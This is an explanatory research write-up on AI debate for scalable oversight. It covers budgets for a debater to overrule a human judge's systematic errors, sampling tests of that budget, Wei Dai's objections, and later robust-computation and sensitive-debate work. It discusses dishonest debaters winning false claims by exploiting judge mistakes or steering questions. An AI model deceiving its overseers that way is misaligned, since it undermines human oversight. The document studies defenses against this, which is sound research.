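Cliff must stay within the budget, and the protocol tests this by drawing questions at random from μ and asking him about each one. People don't have to answer these questions, so the test takes computing time but little human effort.

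If Cliff would overrule the judge on a share r of questions, the chance that he overrules her on none of n sampled questions is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. So if he overrules her on none of about 3,000 sampled questions, we can say with 95% confidence that r is below 0.001.

This test is too strict for a Bob who needs his whole budget. If Cliff's rate is exactly 0.001, he will overrule the judge on an average of three of the 3,000 questions and fail 95% of the time. Even at a tenth of that rate, he would fail about a quarter of the time. To pass reliably, Bob would have to leave many of the judge's errors uncorrected.

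A designer could draw more samples and allow some rejections. With 30,000 samples and a limit of 44 rejections, a Cliff with a rate of 0.1% would pass about 99% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.2% would pass only about 2% of the time. But the designer would then have to plan for a Bob who uses nearly twice his budget. In the example with 10,000 questions, Bob could make up to 20 rewrites in addition to the judge's 10 errors, so Alice would need 31 separate lines instead of 21.

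### Questions that appear in several branches

Cliff has to be ready for any leaf question before the debate begins, so he may have to work out a great deal in advance. It would be easier for Bob to make his choices gradually, as the debate narrows. Irving considers this but doesn't know how to make it work.

Dividing the budget is difficult. Suppose an argument has 100 branches, and Bob waits to see which one the debate enters before choosing 10 questions to overrule. He can then overrule 10 questions in whichever branch comes up, so his choices across all the branches can cover up to 1,000 of the 10,000 questions, or 10% instead of 0.1%.

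The protocol could instead give each branch a share of the budget, but different branches can depend on the same leaf question. For example, two parts of an argument about a program's safety might both depend on whether a certain library checks its inputs. If Bob overrules the judge on that question, the protocol could count the correction against both branches' shares, which would leave him with too little budget to correct her other errors. If it counts the correction against only one share, it has to keep track of a choice made in a part of the argument that the debate may never visit. Bob could also overrule her in one branch and accept her answer in the other, giving the same question two answers. Irving leaves this problem unsolved.

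### Can anyone know the error rate?

Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, raised two objections in the comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The first is that no experiment seems able to establish ε, because many of the questions we would want people to answer have no known correct answers to compare theirs with.

Irving replied that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, for example by giving a team of experts more time. If the designer also knows μ, which Irving acknowledges is hard, comparing these answers with the judge's gives some information about ε. For instance, the designer could give the experts 3,000 leaf questions drawn from μ. If the judge agreed with them on every one, she would probably disagree with them on less than 0.1% of questions drawn from μ. This would take far more work than asking Cliff 3,000 questions,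 and it would miss any error that the experts share with the judge.

His other suggestion is to choose ε based on how much debate can tolerate. A developer would raise ε until the system stopped making progress on a task such as safety research, then lower it slightly. Irving says this option "isn't amazing" but expects developers to set many safety parameters this way. The tuning shows the amount of overruling that true claims can survive, but not how often the judge is wrong. If true claims can tolerate 0.1% and the judge is wrong on 0.3%, the tuning would not reveal the difference.

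Even a budget that is too small gives some protection. Suppose the judge is wrong on 30 of the 10,000 questions and Bob can overrule her on only 10. He has seen the claim, so he can save his budget for errors that matter to it. A false claim that depends on 10 or fewer mistaken answers still fails. To win with a false claim, Alice needs at least 11 separate lines of false support, each based on a different mistake, which a widespread misconception could supply.

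### Can Bob remove the few answers that matter?

Wei Dai's other objection concerns true claims. He imagines replacing the judge with a device that correctly determines whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether one program stops, and μ gives all programs equal weight. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of the total, so Bob can change the device's answers to all of them. Alice can then win only if she can prove her answer without the device.

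He asked whether Bob chooses his set after seeing the main question. In Irving's snapshot version, Bob does, because the debaters receive the question before the protocol saves Cliff. Irving's reply in the comments dealt only with how to set ε and did not answer this objection.

If Bob had to choose before seeing the question, he couldn't target one program. But if he were trained to win as many debates as possible, he might then spend his budget blocking common true claims instead of correcting the judge's errors, and some false claims would succeed. The proof that false claims fail requires that Bob can use his budget against the claim being debated.

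A more promising response is to define μ separately for each topic, using only the leaf questions that debates on that topic could reach. Bob could then overrule the judge on only a small share of the relevant answers. But the limit on the judge's errors would have to hold within every topic, which is least likely where she has a misconception about the topic as a whole.

### Which claims have robust arguments

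Wei Dai also asked how to tell which questions have arguments that survive a share ε of errors. The human debates give some reason for pessimism. Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest arguments for physics answers and found that these could depend on many steps. Some had around 30 sub-claims before half of the argument was written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the final sub-claims, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

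Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are either small enough to check or robust enough to be right unless they contain many flaws. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by such arguments. They were studying obfuscated arguments rather than judge error, but Irving's protocol would exclude many of the same arguments.

A designer may be able to make some arguments more robust by adding redundancy. For example, an argument that a program is safe could combine a mathematical proof, a set of tests and an independent rewrite that behaves identically. Reaching 21 separate lines of argument this way would be difficult, and for some conclusions there may be only one or two good reasons. Chen and colleagues list two open questions: which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough, and how to describe the use of redundancy mathematically.

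### Later work

Later research has developed parts of the idea without solving the whole problem. Guan and colleagues study the robust computations that Chen and colleagues introduced, which have one AI system and no opponent. They measure robustness by the share of the computation's own questions whose answers can change, so they don't need a separate μ. This measure can differ greatly from one that uses μ. For an argument with 200 leaves, a tolerance of 0.1% of its own questions doesn't allow even one wrong answer. In the example with 10,000 questions, Bob's budget of 0.1% under μ lets him change 10 of the 200.

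The method requires the AI system to commit to all its answers before the judge checks a random sample of them. If the system reports a false result for a robust computation, more than a fraction ε of its answers must disagree with the judge's. The chance that t random checks miss all of these disagreements is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. For ε = 0.001, one run of the protocol uses 1,792 checks, which reduces this chance to one in six, and further runs reduce it more. The number of checks doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

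Guan and colleagues tested this using the six-pixel digit classifier from the original debate experiment as the judge. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of pixels from one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit. The largest version needed about 67 million answers, but the verifier typically checked fewer than 80. These checks confirm the classifier's majority answer, so if the classifier usually mistakes a 5 for an 8, they confirm the wrong digit.

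This approach partly protects against steering because debaters can't change the procedure for choosing questions, which is fixed in advance. But someone has to specify the whole computation beforehand, which may be impossible for open-ended research, whereas debaters can work out an argument as they go.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* keeps the opponent and penalises fragile arguments directly. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob wins at once if he can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. The sensitivity limit ρ is the same quantity as in prover-estimator debate. The earlier drug example had a sensitivity of 4, while a claim that needs all 200 leaves has a sensitivity of 200. If Alice's argument passes, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the process repeats one level down.

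The proof treats the judge's answers as correct, but we can extend it to a judge who makes some errors. If Alice's claim is false, a debate with sensitivity ρ and d levels reaches a false leaf with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Suppose the judge is wrong on a share δ of the leaves, weighted by how likely Bob is to reach them. An honest Alice loses at most a share δ of debates, and a dishonest one loses at least 1/ρᵈ − δ. We can tell them apart by repeating the debate if δ is less than half of 1/ρᵈ. With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, the judge could be wrong on just under 0.05% of leaves.

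Here the argument determines the distribution, so nobody has to guess what people ordinarily ask. But Alice chooses the argument, and a dishonest Alice will choose one that leads to the judge's mistakes. The limit on δ would therefore have to hold for every argument she could make, and the protocol does not let Bob correct the judge if the limit fails.

One of the research problems listed by UK AISI directly extends Irving's idea: whether prover-estimator debate could let the estimator, Bob, block questions that exploit systematic human bias. In the earlier example, Bob gave a 2% probability that 57 is prime, and Alice gained 0.98 when the judge said that it was. If Bob could overrule the judge and answer no, Alice would lose 0.02 instead, and he would no longer have a reason to predict the judge's mistake. But he could also give a low probability to a true statement, such as "53 is prime",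 and overrule the judge when Alice objected. A solution would need a limit on Bob's overrulings that covers the judge's real errors and still leaves honest arguments stable enough to win.
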